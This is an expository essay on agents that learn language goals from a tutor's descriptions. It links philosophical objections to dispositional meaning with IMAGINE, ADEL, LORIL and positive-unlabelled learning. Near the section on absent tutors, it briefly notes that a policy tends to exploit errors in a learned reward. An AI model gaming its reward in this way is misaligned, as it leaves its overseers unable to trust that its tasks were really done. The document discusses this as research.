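If the tutor's habits determine what a word means, it is hard to see how she could use the word wrongly. Dispositional theories of meaning in philosophy face the same difficulty, because on these theories a word means whatever its speaker is disposed to apply it to. Saul Kripke raised the best-known objections to them in his 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein.

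In Kripke's arithmetic example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains in detail, someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results for smaller numbers and 5 otherwise. A natural argument that she meant addition is that she is disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit, a dispositional theory implies that she is correctly computing some other function.

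Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, restates the objection with animals. On dark nights, someone who means horse by "horse" may still use the word for a cow that looks like one. Suppose that a tutor on a farm makes the opposite mistake and calls horses "cows" at dusk. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On a simple dispositional theory, "cow" means whatever the tutor is disposed to call a cow.
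2. At dusk, she is disposed to call some horses cows.
3. It follows that her word "cow" means "cow, or horse at dusk", and that she is right every time she uses it.
4. A word with a meaning has conditions of correct use, so it must be possible to use it incorrectly.
5. Calling a horse a cow is an incorrect use of "cow", so the theory is false.

Boghossian points out two faults in the theory. It gives the wrong meaning for this word, and it rules out error by definition for every word.

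Kripke also objected that dispositions are finite. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to take in, and similarly a tutor has no settled habit of describing an episode too long for her to watch. His other objection was that a speaker's dispositions determine only what she will say, not what she ought to say given what her words mean.

This argument weakens the score used by Misra and colleagues less than it weakens the theory, because the score depends on the best response and not on everything the tutor might call by the word. Occasional mistakes by the tutor don't change the best response. If at dusk she calls a cow a cow 90% of the time and a horse a cow 30% of the time, the best response to "bring the cow" is still to bring a cow.

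However, the score also depends on the context, which includes the fact that it is dusk. Suppose the cow is standing in deep shade, and the tutor would call it a cow only 40% of the time but would call a brown horse nearby a cow 60% of the time. Bringing the horse is then the correct response, and bringing the cow gives a regret of 0.20. The next morning the tutor finds a horse in the cowshed and complains that the robot brought the wrong animal. By this definition she has no grounds for complaint, because her words at dusk and in the morning are what she says in two different contexts. The definition allows for her occasionally using a word in an unusual way, but it cannot count her habitual use of a word as wrong.

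The definition is still useful for comparing learning algorithms, which is what Misra and colleagues needed it for. They did not offer it as a theory of meaning. It works well if the robot only has to match how its tutor talks, but it fails if she wants actual cows.

The history reading has the same problem, because horses at dusk become part of the mixture. The truth reading allows the tutor to be wrong, but only if something else has already determined what "cow" is true of. In IMAGINE, the designers determined this when they wrote the tutor's program, but a human tutor has no such program.

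### Appealing to an ideal tutor

Defenders of dispositional theories reply that only the dispositions a speaker has under good conditions count. On this view, the tutor means cow by "cow" because she uses the word for cows when she is wide awake and sees the animal close up in daylight. According to Boghossian, this reply requires a property that all the correct dispositions have and all the incorrect ones lack, and that can be described without mentioning meaning or correctness.

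The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses the philosopher Jared Warren's account of what it takes to mean addition by "plus". In this account, a speaker means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the proportion of her other answers approaches zero as the number of questions grows. A situation is normal if nothing, such as exhaustion or chemicals in the air, is interfering with her general ability to think.

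Critics object that this is circular. A clear-headed person who answers 125 might mean addition and be right, or mean quaddition and be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no description of normal situations could exclude all such alternatives unless it included what the person means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a related dilemma that Kripke had posed about ideal conditions. If the theory describes these conditions physically, for example by giving the speaker a much larger brain, nobody knows what she would say. If it describes them as conditions in which she does what she intends, it assumes what it was supposed to explain.

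Boghossian thinks Kripke asks for too much in the physical case. Physicists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if gases were ideal. Still, some idealisations clearly go too far. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't show that tortoises can overtake hares. Philosophers have no systematic account of which idealisations are acceptable, and Boghossian leaves it to Kripke to show that the ones needed here are unacceptable.

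The reply is hard to apply when collecting training data, because it relies on what the tutor would say in good light, and an agent can learn only from what she does say. The researcher could throw away every description made at dusk, but the agent would then have to apply what it learned about cows in daylight to dark shapes in a field. Alternatively, the tutor could look at the animals again the next morning, but this would take more of her time and delay the feedback.

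The researcher also has to know which conditions lead to mistakes. Light is easy to measure, but the tutor might also confuse mules with horses at noon. Finding this out requires an independent record of what the animals were, such as ear tags. If every animal has a tag, the researcher could reward the robot according to the tags and would not need a tutor to identify cows. If only a sample have tags, the researcher can use them to estimate how often the tutor is wrong in various conditions, and then filter the rest of her descriptions. The circularity in the philosophical reply then becomes the practical task of checking a sample, and the quality of the filter depends on the quality of that sample.

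Another reply appeals to other speakers. On the communitarian account that Boghossian discusses, a use of a word is correct if it agrees with how the community is disposed to use it. The equivalent in data collection is to ask several tutors and take the majority answer. This takes several times the work and removes one tutor's quirks, but not illusions that the tutors share. If horses look like cows to everyone at dusk, the majority answer for a horse seen at dusk will be "cow". Boghossian accepts that a whole community can go wrong in this way. He suggests that communitarians are best understood as offering a weaker substitute for truth, on the grounds that nothing stronger is available.

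A reply based on David Lewis's work needs no extra data. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others and are therefore better candidates for what a word means. "Cow" is a better candidate than "cow, or horse at dusk" because the second joins two unlike things with an "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether one notion of naturalness can cover both animals and mathematical functions. Machine learning has a rough counterpart to this idea, since a network's design makes some meanings easier to learn than others. That helps only if the easier meanings are also the ones people have in mind.

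### Is a reliable link enough?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have meanings of their own, and not just meanings that people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Learning from descriptions seems to offer an answer, because it ties an agent's words to events in its world. For example, the agent reliably moves the cup when it receives "move the cup".

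Reliability alone doesn't settle what the word means, for much the same reason that dispositions don't. In causal theories of meaning, this is called the disjunction problem, a name the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to Jerry Fodor. If a blow to the head can trigger someone's symbol for a dog, a theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". Making the link more reliable doesn't help if the mistakes are reliable too, as they are with horses at dusk.

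Fred Dretske tried to separate the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from those that don't by asking what function the link between symbol and cause serves. For an agent that learns from descriptions, the most obvious function of its classifier is to match the tutor's sentences. If the tutor calls horses "cows" at dusk, a classifier that does the same is performing that function perfectly. So on this account, what the agent's word means still depends on what the tutor's word means.

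Harnad required more than a link. In his proposal, a machine must be able to pick out members of a category from its sensory input, and category names must combine so that new phrases get their meaning from familiar parts. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse" without having seen one.

By this standard, one agent's words can be better grounded than another's even when their links are equally reliable. In Chan and colleagues' Doom experiments, the agent that read words and the one that received arbitrary symbols did equally well on instructions about one object, but the agent that read words did far better on instructions that combined two.

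IMAGINE meets part of Harnad's standard because it can combine words into goals it has never heard. But it doesn't have to recognise a cactus by sight, because its designers give it each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers. They did not give it the categories "animal" and "plant", which it had to learn from the tutor's sentences.

### Growing plants

IMAGINE also tests what happens when an agent applies a word to things the tutor never paired it with. In its simulated world, animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The tutor described growing animals with sentences such as "you grow red cat". Colas and colleagues withheld every sentence that combined "grow" with the name of a plant, "plant" or "living thing".

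In tests on goals such as "grow red cactus", the agent brought food and water to plants equally often, as it would for animals, until it began making up its own goals. Once it started practising goals of this kind, it gradually shifted towards water, although the tutor never told it that food does not work on plants.

The description reading gives the agent no guidance on "grow red cactus". The tutor never says "you grow red cactus", so the describing probability is 0 for every outcome, and doing nothing scores as well as watering the plant. Asking what she would say with a larger vocabulary appeals to an ideal tutor again. The history reading also fails, because she has never said the sentence about any episode. The truth reading gives an answer if the phrase gets its meaning from its parts. "Grow red cactus" is then true if a red cactus has become bigger.

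IMAGINE's two networks responded differently to new sentences about growing plants. The policy had learned to carry food or water to an object when told to "grow" it, and it did the same with plants. The classifier had learned to check whether the object grew, and it applied the same test to plants. When the agent brought food to a cactus, the cactus stayed the same size and there was no reward. When it brought water, the cactus grew and the classifier gave a reward. Reinforcement learning then moved the policy towards bringing water. The agent could correct its policy because a separate network judged success.

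The classifier could have learned the wrong test. Animals get bigger when they receive food or water, so the tutor's sentences about animals fit both "it got bigger" and "it received food or water". This is a small case of the indeterminacy that the philosopher W. V. Quine described. Only "it got bigger" gives the right answer for a plant that has received food.

The classifier's design made it easier to learn "grow" as "the object got bigger" than as "it received food or water". Its input includes how much each object has changed during the episode, which it needs to distinguish a cactus that has grown from one that was large to begin with. When it scores an object, it has information about only that object and the agent's own body, so it cannot directly detect food or water beside the cactus. This makes "it received food or water" very hard to learn. Because the same network scores every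 object, what it learns from a growing cat also applies to a growing cactus. When Colas and colleagues inspected one trained agent, they found that "grow" made the classifier emphasise the change in an object's size, while the policy also emphasised the object's position.

Colas and colleagues found that practice on some plants helped the agent with others. When they let it make up only about half of its usual new goals, it did about as well on the plant-growing goals it had not made up as on those it had, and better on both than agents that made up no goals. However, this kind of extension needs familiar words, and the agent failed on goals containing "flower", which it had never heard. To "grasp any flower", it would have had to guess that the unfamiliar word referred to the unfamiliar object.

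The agent also had more help with plants than the withheld sentences suggest. The tutor never said that plants need water, but whenever the agent chose to grow a plant, the tutor put water in the scene. Food was there only by chance.

The tutor may also have used "grow" for a plant during training. The grammar includes sentences such as "grow any red thing", and the list of withheld goals does not include them. If the agent watered a red rose early in training, the tutor would presumably have said "you grow any red thing", giving the classifier a direct example of a growing plant. In that case, the agent was partly applying "grow" to new names for things it had already seen grow.

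## When descriptions carry enough information to teach a goal

IMAGINE's tutor stated every true description its vocabulary allowed. A tutor who gives one sentence per attempt gives the agent much less to learn from. If that sentence is always "you did something", the agent will learn nothing however long it practises. Nguyen and colleagues worked out conditions under which one sentence per attempt is enough, and Misra and colleagues later calculated how many attempts learning can take.

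### One episode of ADEL

Nguyen and colleagues separate the rules of the interaction from the learning algorithm. Under the rules, called ILIAD (Interactive Learning from Activity Description), the agent receives a starting situation, a request and, after its attempt, one description. It never sees a reward or a demonstration.

ILIAD leaves open how the agent decides what to try and how it learns from the tutor's sentence. The algorithm ADEL (Activity-Description Explorative Learner) settles both:

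1. The world supplies a starting situation and a request, such as "push the cup".
2. The agent makes an attempt. It samples from a mixture of two policies: an exploration policy with weight λ, which ignores the request and produces generally plausible behaviour, and its own goal-conditioned policy with weight 1 − λ.
3. The tutor describes the attempt, for example as "you dragged the cup".
4. The agent stores the attempt together with the description. The original request plays no further part.
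5. The agent retrains its policy on the stored pairs by self-imitation.
6. The agent multiplies λ by a number below 1, so that exploration gradually fades.

At the start, the agent's own policy is useless because it hasn't learned what any words mean, so the exploration policy has to produce behaviour worth describing.

### Two conditions on the tutor's words

The first condition is that the tutor uses goal words the same way as the people making requests. Suppose a perfect agent carries out the requests people actually make, and that when it drags the cup, the request was "drag the cup" 90% of the time and "push the cup" 10% of the time. A consistent tutor who sees a drag will then describe it as a drag 90% of the time and as a push 10% of the time.

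A tutor's descriptions must distinguish between outcomes as well as be consistent. A tutor who describes everything as "you did something" is consistent if people only ever ask the agent to do something, but the description is the same for every outcome.

Nguyen and colleagues express this second condition with a table of describing probabilities for each starting situation. Each table has a row for each sentence and a column for each action. Given how often the agent takes each action, the table determines how often the tutor says each sentence. The agent has to work backwards, from how often people make each request to how often it should take each action. It can do this only if different mixtures of actions always produce different mixtures of sentences.

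The table's smallest singular value, σ_min, measures how well descriptions distinguish between mixtures of actions. If two mixtures of actions are a certain distance apart, the resulting mixtures of sentences are at least σ_min times that distance apart. The condition requires σ_min to be above zero for every starting situation.

This condition is demanding because the table needs at least as many sentences as actions. A tutor with two sentences cannot satisfy it for an agent with three actions. It also fails if the tutor describes two actions in exactly the same way, for example pushing the cup with the left side of the gripper and pushing it with the right. An agent can sometimes do well even when the condition fails, since someone who wants the cup moved may not care which side of the gripper pushes it.

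### The guarantee

Let P⋆(a | s) be how often a perfect agent would take action a in starting situation s, averaged over all the requests people make there. Let P̄(a | s) be how often the learner has taken that action, averaged over t rounds of training. Theorem 1 of Nguyen and colleagues limits the distance between the two:

‖P⋆(a | s) − P̄(a | s)‖ ≤ (1 / σ_min) × √(2 ln|A| / t)

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and it loosens as σ_min shrinks.

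The proof depends on how retraining changes the agent's habits. If people often ask for a drag but the tutor rarely describes one, drags become more common in the next round. In each round, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's habits and the perfect agent's falls by at least the current mismatch between the frequencies of descriptions and requests, which is also measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The habits start at most ln|A| away, so the mismatch cannot stay large for long. Because σ_min is above zero, matching the sentence frequencies also means matching the action frequencies.

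The theorem concerns the agent's overall behavior, not its response to a particular request. To learn how to respond to particular requests, the agent trains once more on descriptions of attempts made with its average policy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the perfect agent's as the number of rounds grows.

The guarantee covers only one-step tasks, although a sequence of movements can count as one step if the agent chooses the whole sequence at the start. It requires a perfectly consistent tutor and a network flexible enough to represent the ideal result of every round. The proof also assumes that in each round the agent collects unlimited descriptions, rather than those from a single episode, and fits them perfectly, so the theorem doesn't show how many sentences a tutor would have to say.

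### Pushing and dragging

Suppose a robot arm can either push a cup from behind or drag it by the handle. The tutor uses the usual sentence for each outcome with probability q and the other sentence with probability 1 − q.

| | Push | Drag |
|---|---|---|
| "You pushed the cup" | q | 1 − q |
| "You dragged the cup" | 1 − q | q |

If q is at least 0.5, the smallest singular value of this table is 2q − 1. If the arm replaces one drag with a push, the added push raises the expected number of "you pushed the cup" descriptions by q, and the lost drag lowers it by 1 − q, for a net change of 2q − 1. The tutor's descriptions therefore reflect 0.8 of the change in behaviour when q is 0.9, but only 0.1 of it when q is 0.55.

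Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.55 therefore makes the bound 8 times looser. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so it takes 64 times as many rounds to make up for this.

For the arm, suppose a perfect agent would push the cup in 80% of tasks and the learner starts at 50%. When q is 0.9, three rounds raise the learner's share of pushes to 69%, 76% and then 78%. When q is 0.55, the first round raises it only to 50.3%, and it takes about 330 rounds to reach 78%. (The ratio between the two numbers of rounds isn't exactly 64 because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error.) When q is 0.5, the share stays at 50% because the tutor uses each sentence equally often for both outcomes, so the learner can't learn anything from the descriptions.

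This models loose usage rather than a tutor's mistake. Because the tutor is consistent, the people making requests mix the two verbs as much as she does, so someone who asks for a push is sometimes content with a drag. If the tutor alone mixed the verbs, she would be inconsistent and the theorem would not apply.

Harmless variety in the tutor's wording also loosens the bound. Suppose the tutor has four equally likely ways to describe a push and four different ones for a drag. Every sentence still identifies the action, and with unlimited data the agent learns as fast as it would from one sentence per action. But σ_min falls from 1 to 0.5, which makes the bound twice as loose. This happens because one step in the proof understates differences in sentence frequencies when they are spread over many sentences.

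### Following directions and editing words

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on tasks well beyond those the theorem covers. In the navigation task, an agent moved through photographs of real houses, with about 117 locations per house, following directions that averaged 26 words. It succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the goal. In the word-editing task, the agent received a word and a request such as "replace all n with c", and had to write a regular expression that made the change.

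The experimenters simulated the tutors by training a language model to describe what the agent did, using existing datasets of human requests paired with correct solutions. For each poor attempt, this model proposed several descriptions, and a second model tried to carry them out. The tutor kept only the descriptions that led the second model to do something similar to the agent's attempt, then picked one at random or said nothing. If the attempt was close to correct, the tutor instead used a sentence a person had written for that task.

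The word-editing tutor saw words before and after the change, but not the regular expression. If "embolden" became "emboldec", the tutor could not tell whether the agent had replaced every n or just the last letter. The experimenters therefore showed it five pairs of words at a time. If "now" also became "cow", the rule could not be to replace the last letter.

| Training signal | Navigation: success on test tasks | Navigation: episodes to reach 30% | Word editing: success on test tasks | Word editing: episodes to reach 85% |
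|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions (ADEL) | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Reward for success only | 20.5% | Never | 0% | Never |
| Reward for partial success | 11.3% | Never | 0% | Never |

The episode counts refer to success on a separate set of validation tasks. Imitation needed fewer episodes than ADEL, and the gap was larger in navigation than in word editing. The agents that learned from reward did not reach either target even after more than a million episodes, and in word editing they never learned to write a valid regular expression.

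These results probably make descriptions look somewhat more effective than they are. The tutor's sentences and the requests came from the same datasets, so the tutor was roughly consistent by design. The tutor also needed the correct solution to decide when to use a human sentence. A person who watched the agent without knowing its task could not have made that decision.

The exploration policy was essential. It followed random shortest paths in navigation and picked from a collection of ready-made regular expressions in word editing. Without it, success on the validation tasks was 0% in navigation and 0.2% in word editing. When it produced all the attempts, success was 29% and 56%, compared with 32% and 88% for an equal mixture.

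The version of ADEL in the proof has no exploration policy, because an agent that starts by acting at random and collects unlimited data will eventually try everything without one. A real agent typing random characters will almost never produce a useful regular expression. The proof therefore doesn't address how to explore with limited data, which mattered most in practice.

In the reported experiments, exploration also did not decrease over time, and λ stayed at 0.5. In a separate comparison, reducing λ in stages cut the number of episodes needed for word editing from 608,000 to as few as 368,000, but the final success rate was slightly lower.

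### When there are too many possible responses

Misra and colleagues count individual attempts rather than rounds with unlimited data. They define regret as the total shortfall in describing probability. They prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a tutor for whom regret after T attempts is at least of order √(KT), where K is the number of possible responses.

Their hard case has two instructions, A and B. The tutor describes all but one response as A half the time and as B half the time. She describes the remaining response as A with probability 1/2 + √(K/T), where K is the number of responses and T is the number of attempts. With 100 responses and 10,000 attempts, that probability is 60%.

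The agent needs roughly 100 tries per response to notice a difference between 50% and 60%, so checking 100 responses uses up all 10,000 attempts. Until it finds the exception, it loses 0.1 each time the instruction is A. It has to check each response separately because the description of one gives it no information about the others. A robot that chooses between four directions at each of ten steps has over a million possible routes.

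Theorem 1, whose bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, doesn't apply to the hard case. That case has only two sentences, so σ_min is zero as soon as there are more than two responses. To satisfy the theorem's condition for a million routes, a tutor would need at least a million different sentences, so the bound's slow growth is less reassuring than it looks.

Misra and colleagues avoid the lower bound by assuming that the table of describing probabilities has low rank. Each response in its context has a short list of numbers, g, such as how far the cup moved and in which direction. Each sentence has its own list of weights, f. The describing probability comes from multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The agent knows g but has to learn f, so a description of one push gives it information about every response with similar values of g.

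Knowing the features matters more here than the low rank. The table in the hard case has only two rows, so its rank is at most two. The agent struggles because it doesn't know which response is unusual, which it could tell if it knew g. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes substantially harder if the agent also has to learn g.

Before each attempt, their algorithm, LORIL (Learning in Low-Rank models from Instruction Labels), finds the weights f that best explain all the descriptions so far. It uses these weights to estimate how likely the tutor is to describe each possible response with the current instruction. It adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for responses whose features are unlike those it has already tried, and chooses the response with the highest total. Its regret still grows with √T, but depends on the number of features and the size of the set of candidate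 models for f, not on the number of responses.

Misra and colleagues tested LORIL on an artificial problem that met its assumptions, where its regret was 12.3% lower than that of the next best method. In a second test, the agent had to pick the image that matched an instruction about an object's type and colour, using features from a network trained to reconstruct images. The low-rank assumption did not hold in this test, but LORIL's regret was still 4.8% lower than the next best method's. The other methods were choosing at random, always choosing the response with the best estimate, and usually choosing that response but occasionally choosing at random.

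These gains are modest, and Misra and colleagues note that they did not design the tasks to make exploration difficult. In the image task, the agent could also score every option before choosing. LORIL's choice becomes hard to compute when there are millions of possible responses, as there are for a robot planning a route, and Misra and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Later theory of learning from language

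More recent theory mostly covers feedback in general, including criticism and advice. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study an agent that receives language feedback but never sees its reward. The agent considers many hypotheses about its task and rejects those that contradict the feedback. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which feedback on earlier actions still leaves real doubt about the reward for the next one.

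In one of their examples, the agent must find a hidden solution with L steps and S options for each step. If the feedback reveals only whether the whole solution is right, the difficulty grows as S to the power L. If it identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty grows as S × L, and if it also corrects that step, the difficulty grows as L. With ten options and five steps, these come to 100,000, 50 and 5, ignoring constant factors.

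A description such as "you moved the cup" doesn't fit any of these categories, because it doesn't mention success or failure. The framework also assumes that the agent can already tell whether a sentence contradicts a hypothesis. That is reasonable for a pretrained language model, but ADEL's agent starts without understanding any words. The theory therefore applies best to recent systems, in which the agent already knows the language and only has to learn the task.

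Xu, Nie and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm, HELiX, grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4, so its average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. A version that used a language model to generate and compare hypotheses did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model reasoning through one line of thought per move. Like σ_min, their measure can make an easy problem look impossible. If the feedback states the best action but leaves the rewards of other actions unknown, the dimension can be infinite, even though the agent only has to take the stated action.

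An agent without a reward must also work out which feedback indicates success. In *interaction-grounded learning*, a hidden reward influences the feedback, such as a user's facial expression. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) notes that learning is impossible unless something breaks the symmetry between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent could take every frown as a sign of success. Descriptions avoid this problem because they use words the same way requests do. The agent can match "push" in a request with "push" in a description without knowing whether anyone was pleased.

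*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model in much the same way as ADEL. The model learns to produce its own earlier responses when given the feedback they received, such as "correct but redundant". As in other self-imitation, training weights the model's earlier probability of giving each response by how likely that response is to receive the feedback.

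Luo and colleagues also show that this maximises the average logarithm of the feedback's probability, minus a penalty for departing from the model's previous behaviour. This helps explain why self-imitation only partly follows the tutor's usage after one round of training. They then repeat the process, prompting the model for responses that will get positive feedback and collecting new comments on them. In early experiments, the method matched or beat standard methods that turn feedback into a number.

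*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues that language can help early in training, before the model's behaviour has changed. When successes are rare, reward provides little information, and that information may concern only a few aspects of what the network represents. Training the model to predict the feedback as well gives it information about other aspects.

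Better information can still make an agent worse if the training objective is badly chosen. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, study a language model that learns from a copy of itself that has seen the feedback. In one example, the three possible answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The copy does better on average, but gives the answer worth 0.5 much less often than the model does. A common objective penalises the model for this difference, which can make the worst answer more likely.

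Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training the model to predict the copy's answers avoids this problem. The proof doesn't apply to ADEL because its objective, though it has the same form, trains the agent to imitate its own attempts rather than those of a better copy.

For tasks with many steps, the closest results concern goals that are states or total rewards, not sentences. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analyse agents that repeatedly relabel their episodes with what they achieved and imitate them. This leads to optimal behaviour in a world without chance and close to optimal behaviour in a world with a little randomness, although the proof for unlimited repetition in the second case needs extra conditions or a variant that always keeps some random actions. With more randomness,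 a tiny change in the odds can cause a sudden change in how often the agent reaches its goals. The close-to-optimal result probably applies to a robot arm that pushes cups across a dry table, but it may not apply if the arm flicks them across a wet one, where their movement is harder to predict.

### Tutors who change

Most of this theory assumes that the tutor's habits stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues model the tutor as a fixed set of probabilities for giving each description. Misra and colleagues let the instructions and situations change in whatever way is worst for the agent, but they also keep the tutor fixed.

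*Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who gave instructions in a collaborative task used more complex language as their partners became more skilled. Earlier studies, mostly of games in which one player identifies an object for another, had found that language became simpler as the players settled on conventions. These results suggest that a tutor's probability of using each description will change over time, and that whether the language becomes simpler or more complex depends on the task, although neither result is about descriptions of outcomes.

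A tutor may also get tired. Suppose she starts a session of describing pushes and drags with q at 0.9, but picks her verbs at random in the second half. If the agent trains on the whole session, q averages 0.7, and the smallest singular value falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the people making requests still choose their verbs as carefully as before, the tutor has also become inconsistent, and the guarantee no longer holds.

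The tutor might also change her mind about what counts as a push. Both ADEL and LORIL keep learning from her old descriptions as if they were new. LORIL's exploration bonus shrinks as descriptions accumulate, no matter how old they are, so the agent can become confident about a usage she has abandoned. Discarding old descriptions would help, but keeping only the latest quarter would roughly double the random error in the agent's estimates of her current usage.

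## Missing descriptions and what the agent infers from silence

If a tutor is out of the room when a robot arm grasps a red cup, the arm has one fewer episode to learn from. If she is watching but says only "you touched the table", the arm may learn something false, because some agents assume that whatever the tutor didn't mention didn't happen. Such an agent has to know whether the tutor is there, because otherwise it would mark every goal it knows as failed whenever she was away.

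### When the tutor is away

Colas and colleagues tested IMAGINE, the agent that uses a classifier to judge its own practice, with a tutor present for only a tenth of the episodes. In one version, the tutor had a 10% chance of being present in each episode. In the other, it was present throughout the first tenth of training and absent afterwards. They ran each version five times and scored the agent on goals that the tutor never mentions.

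When the tutor's visits were scattered, agents that made up goals did about as well as agents that made up none but heard from the tutor after every episode (51% success). Losing nine-tenths of the descriptions therefore roughly cancelled the gain from making up goals. When the same amount of description came at the start, agents that made up goals did significantly better than the 51% group.

Colas and colleagues compare this to children, who need less attention as they grow up, but they did not test why the timing matters. A likely reason is that the classifier supplies the rewards for all later practice. Training lasted about 96,000 episodes. The agent with the early tutor had received all its descriptions after the first 9,600, so it could practise for the remaining 86,400 with a fully trained classifier. By then, the agent with scattered visits had received descriptions of only about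 960 episodes, and its classifier did not catch up until the end of training. That agent also had fewer sentences to practise or recombine early on.

Early descriptions cover only what a beginner does, so when a skilled agent reaches situations the tutor never saw, its classifier has to extrapolate. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) warns that a policy tends to exploit errors in a learned reward. It proposes training a second classifier to recognise the states where the learned reward is accurate.

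In their Doom experiments with seven objects, Chan and colleagues also stopped the descriptions early. The table gives success rates for the agent that read instructions word by word.

| Descriptions given during | Training instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All of training | 80% | 76% |
| The first 10% of frames | 75% | 74% |
| The first 1% of frames | 73% | 66% |

Without any descriptions, the agent succeeded 8% of the time on the training instructions. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but even 1% of the descriptions clearly helped a lot.

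Unlike IMAGINE, this agent received a reward of 1 throughout training whenever it reached the object in its instruction. The descriptions only had to make it good enough to earn that reward regularly, and then it could keep learning without a tutor. Chan and colleagues did not try spreading the same number of descriptions over all of training, so their results don't show whether giving them early was better.

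### What silence does to a classifier

Suppose the tutor is present but doesn't mention everything. She says "you grasped the red cup" with probability c when it is true and never when it is false. Like IMAGINE, the agent labels each known sentence 1 if it hears it and 0 if it doesn't.

If c is 0.3, then 100 successful grasps produce about 30 ones and 70 zeros. Nothing in the grasps separates the 30 from the 70, so the classifier has to give them all the same score, p. The standard training loss for these grasps averages −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals c. A well-trained classifier therefore gives every successful grasp a score of 0.3 and every failure a score of 0.

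These scores still rank successes above failures. But 0.3 is below IMAGINE's threshold of 0.5, so the arm would never receive a reward for grasping the cup. More data would not help, because the labels record whether the tutor said the sentence, and 0.3 is the correct probability of that.

When c varies from place to place, the meaning of the goal changes. Suppose the tutor mentions the grasp 90% of the time when the cup is in the centre of the table and 20% of the time when it is at the edge, where she can't see it well. The classifier learns scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and only the first is high enough to count as success. "Grasp the red cup" has come to mean grasping it in the centre, even though everything the tutor said was true. An arm that practises with these rewards may leave a cup at the edge alone, or carry it to the centre before treating the goal as achieved.

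Self-imitation avoids this error because it ignores silence, but it needs 4.5 times as many successful grasps at the edge as in the centre to collect the same number of examples.

### Rebalancing and its limits

IMAGINE rebalances its training data so that a fifth of the examples for each sentence are positive, which partly protects it from missing descriptions. Suppose the arm grasps the red cup in 2% of its episodes and c is 0.2 everywhere. Then 0.4% of all episodes are labeled 1, and 1.6% are grasps wrongly labeled 0. Rebalancing raises the share of ones to 20%, while the unmentioned grasps make up only about 1.3% of the examples because real failures far outnumber them. The score for a successful grasp rises from 0.2 to about 0.94, well above the threshold.

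The protection weakens as the agent improves. If the arm grasps the cup in 40% of its episodes, unmentioned grasps make up about 28% of the rebalanced examples and the score falls to 0.42, so the arm would stop being rewarded for grasping the cup because it had become good at it. IMAGINE has so many goals that it rarely reaches any one of them this often, but an arm with three goals easily could.

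*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a similar decline in agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier learns to give high scores to the expert's episodes and low scores to the agent's. This works at first because the agent always fails. As the agent improves, more of its successes count as negative examples, and the reward for succeeding can fall as low as the reward for failing.

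### A tutor who gives two sentences

Colas and colleagues also tested a tutor that did not describe everything. It gave one positive description, which was true of the outcome, and one negative description, which was not. In one version it did this after every episode, and in another after half of them. Over five runs, the agents in both versions did as well as agents that had an exhaustive tutor but made up no goals.

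That is a good result for so little information. Once the agent knows all 192 of the tutor's sentences, an exhaustive tutor in effect labels all 192 after every episode. This tutor labelled only two per episode, or one on average in the second version.

However, the agent in this test didn't have to make the harmful inference from silence, because the tutor supplied the negatives. The agent had fewer labels, but they were all correct.

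If the agent had still counted every unmentioned sentence as false, many labels would have been wrong. When it grasps a red cat, at least five of the tutor's sentences are true, including "you grasp red cat", "you grasp any cat" and "you grasp any red thing". A tutor that picked one of them at random would mention each at most 20% of the time, and the agent would record four or more true sentences as false after a single success. Rebalancing might still have let the agent learn the rarer goals, but Colas and colleagues did not test this version.

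### Dividing by the rate of mention

Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled examples. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) addresses it for a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Every protein in the database belongs there, but a missing protein may also belong there and not have been added yet.

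Their solution assumes that omission is completely random, so that every true case has the same probability c of getting a label. For a tutor, the argument runs as follows:

1. She says a sentence only if it is true, so the probability that she says it about outcome x is the probability that it is true of x, multiplied by the probability that she mentions it if true.
2. If omission is completely random, the second probability is c for every x.
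3. Dividing the classifier's score by c therefore gives the probability that the sentence is true.

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c has the same effect. With c at 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.15, so the successful grasps that score 0.3 pass.

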